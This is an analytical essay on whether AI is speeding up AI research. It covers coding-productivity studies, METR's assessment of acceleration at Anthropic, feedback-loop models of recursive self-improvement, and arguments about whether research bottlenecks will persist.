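Studies of programmers give some idea of how much a gain in one task increases output of the finished product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI tools raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. Amdahl's law would predict this result if writing code made up a little over a third of the work behind a release and became 2.8 times as fast while nothing else changed. The match is only suggestive, because activity also rises when people write code of little value, and newer releases may contain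 more than older ones.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports a larger rise in coding. Its *When AI builds itself* describes how staff at first wrote all their code themselves, then copied snippets from chatbots, and now use agents that can write and edit whole files. *RSI Is the New AGI* (RSI stands for "recursive self-improvement") reports that Claude writes 80 percent of the company's code, up from less than 5 percent before the preview release of its coding tool, and that each person produces eight times as much code as before. These figures measure an input, since a model can write most of the code while people still decide what to build and whether it works.

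METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, examined a research task with a clearer result. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements made the training 33 times as fast. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had an AI model estimate the work behind each improvement. Both methods gave an estimate of about 16 hours of work for each 1 percent gain in speed, with most of that time spent on ideas that failed.

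METR then gave six AI models a budget of up to $10,000 to try to improve a highly optimised version. They made only small contributions. This is evidence against the idea that current models can carry on any line of research by themselves, but the test was hard because people had already made 78 rounds of improvements.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such an agent to a robot that helps to pick apples. A robot that can reach only the lower branches will clear them quickly and leave the rest to people, so its early speed is a poor guide to how long the whole harvest will take. A taller robot would start a new burst of picking, so it also matters how quickly the models' reach extends.

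### The pace of progress at Anthropic

The most direct measurement of AI's effect on AI progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team reviewed test scores of released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

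The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's overall judgement that progress on well-defined tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

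METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the present acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If progress rose from one unit a year to two, AI would have added about 0.8 units.

The estimated size of the effect depends on the method and data used. Lorica notes that different ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Infobae adds that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. The index also consists of tasks that are easy to check, and AI systems improve fastest on such tasks. The result also depends heavily on unreleased models. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI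 in 2027*, grants that with public models alone one could still argue that there was a single jump and no change in the underlying rate.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He accepted that the redactions make its work harder to verify, but said the details could help others go faster. Anthropic was also preparing to go public at the time, and investors may like to hear of rapid progress. That isn't a reason to dismiss METR's conclusions, which it reached itself, but they rest more on trust than a published measurement normally does.

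Staff reported much larger gains than the index shows. In informal polls, those using the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats such answers as very weak evidence, and its review in May had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and its framing (METR, 2026). If the answers were right, they could still be consistent with a 1.8-fold gain for the company. Under Amdahl's law, that would be the overall gain if about half of the work became 12 times as fast and the rest stayed at the same speed. Duplicated research or a shortage of computing power could produce the same gap, so its size doesn't identify the bottleneck.

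Until this autumn, Anthropic had reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. Its safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that meeting this threshold requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI to be a plausible cause. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed an early warning threshold.

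### How strong the feedback is

A doubled pace does not mean that progress will keep accelerating by itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when it would do so with no further growth in staff or computing power. They follow one improvement around the loop:

1. Algorithms that are 1 percent more efficient raise a model's score on the Epoch index by about 0.065 points.
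2. Each point raises research effort by about 9 percent, so 0.065 points raise it by about 0.6 percent.
3. Research effort that is 0.6 percent higher makes algorithms about 0.6 percent more efficient.

The second round is smaller than the first, so the effect dies out. It would sustain itself if each point raised research effort by at least 15 percent. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" but has been getting stronger.

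Feedback below the threshold can still more than double the effect of the original improvement, because the successive gains of 1, 0.6, 0.35 percent and so on eventually add up to about 2.4 percent. METR's doubling is therefore compatible with a loop that can't sustain itself. The comparison is loose, because capabilities also depend on training compute and the later rounds take time.

The 9 percent figure comes from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, and the threshold is just as uncertain. The threshold calculation assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year while research inputs also triple. Cunningham and colleagues list other estimates of algorithmic progress, from 2.5-fold a year at the frontier to tenfold. The threshold would be 18 percent with 2.5-fold progress and about 7 percent with tenfold progress, in which case the present feedback of 9 percent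 would already be strong enough. But OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are growing faster than the calculation assumes, the returns are lower and the threshold is higher.

Acceleration could also begin and then stop. AI may improve some algorithms and not others, for example by writing code that makes chips run faster but not by finding new designs for models. If that code already uses half of a chip's capacity, further improvements can at most double the chip's speed. Cunningham and colleagues call a brief acceleration of this kind a "growth spurt". They also warn that AI might become much better at AI research without becoming much more useful elsewhere. In one survey they cite, nine in ten of more than 5,000 executives said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their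 firms in the past three years.

Ramez Naam, whose article on Intel gave Vinding his main example, makes a stronger case against an explosion. His *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. If he means strength in the same sense, each improvement leads to another 10 to 20 percent as large in the next round, and AI would eventually speed up progress by only about 11 to 25 percent. That is below METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times, although the lowest of METR's calculations would fit. The later evidence from Anthropic thus counts against his estimate, but not against his conclusion that the loop is still too weak to sustain itself.

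His best evidence is about how long AI can work alone. In OpenAI's internal data, models working without human help completed 86 percent of research tasks that would have taken a person less than 15 minutes. They succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks that take a person about 15 minutes, and that task length was no longer in July than the average for the year so far. On METR's benchmark of coding tasks, a leading model had the same success rate on three-hour tasks. In Anthropic's own chart, AI collaborated on or led more than 90 percent of the company's research tasks but completed none of them fully autonomously.

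In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam added data from Google in November and found that OpenAI's figure had grown far more slowly from June to October than popular forecasts implied. Researchers may hand over harder tasks as the models improve, which would hide some progress. But a test in which the user can step in is closer to real research than a benchmark with a fixed answer.

These findings are consistent with METR's. At Anthropic, too, most of the gain came from AI that assisted people, and a model that needs help every 15 minutes can still save a researcher a lot of time. The findings matter more for what happens next, because people still have to do their part of the work when AI only assists them.

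### Whether the last bottlenecks give way

On one reading, bottlenecks persist as tools improve. Each advance makes some tasks cheap and leaves people with those hardest to automate, as it has for two centuries. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* cites work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that AI progress has sped up but that each unit of it costs more than the last. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* gives a reason to expect bottlenecks outside mathematics and coding. Developers can generate training problems in those two fields and check the answers automatically, but most other work can't be checked this way, so models may need far more real-world data.

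On the other reading, the bottlenecks are the tasks that machines have not yet taken over. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu count slow automation among the more compelling reasons to doubt explosive growth. They still think slow automation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because the last tasks that machines take over are also the last bottlenecks. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Noahpinion also quotes, argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from failing at addition to solving a famous open problem within about three years.

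*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) helps separate the two readings. Greater efficiency lets the same chips run more AI researchers, while greater capability shrinks the share of research tasks that only people can do. Efficiency gains alone soon reach a ceiling, as in the column for an elasticity of 0.5, but capability gains raise that ceiling. In the example with 100 tasks, if the share left to people halved every year, output would double every year even though people never automated the last task. *Bridging Distant Ideas* reports a similar result from a model by Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. The possible limit on experiments remains in both cases.

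If bottlenecks persist, each of the next few generations of models should speed up research by less than the one before, even if it is much better at coding, and researchers should spend a growing part of their time on the same few tasks. Software releases would continue to lag far behind the amount of code. If bottlenecks give way, that gap should narrow, and the share of research tasks that AI completes without help should rise from zero and keep rising.

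Zvi reports that the published estimates of Anthropic's acceleration rose from at least 1.5 to 1.7 and then 1.9 within about six weeks. But the last increase came from adding unreleased models to the data, so the three numbers are not a trend. A series that used the same method for several model generations would be much more informative.

To test more directly whether computing power limits AI progress, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies randomly assign teams different amounts of research labour and computing power, using AI agents as the labour to save money. If teams with twice as many agents and the same chips made hardly any more progress, experiments would be the bottleneck, and better AI researchers would help little without more hardware. If those teams moved nearly twice as fast, a fixed stock of chips would be a much weaker reason to expect AI progress to slow down.
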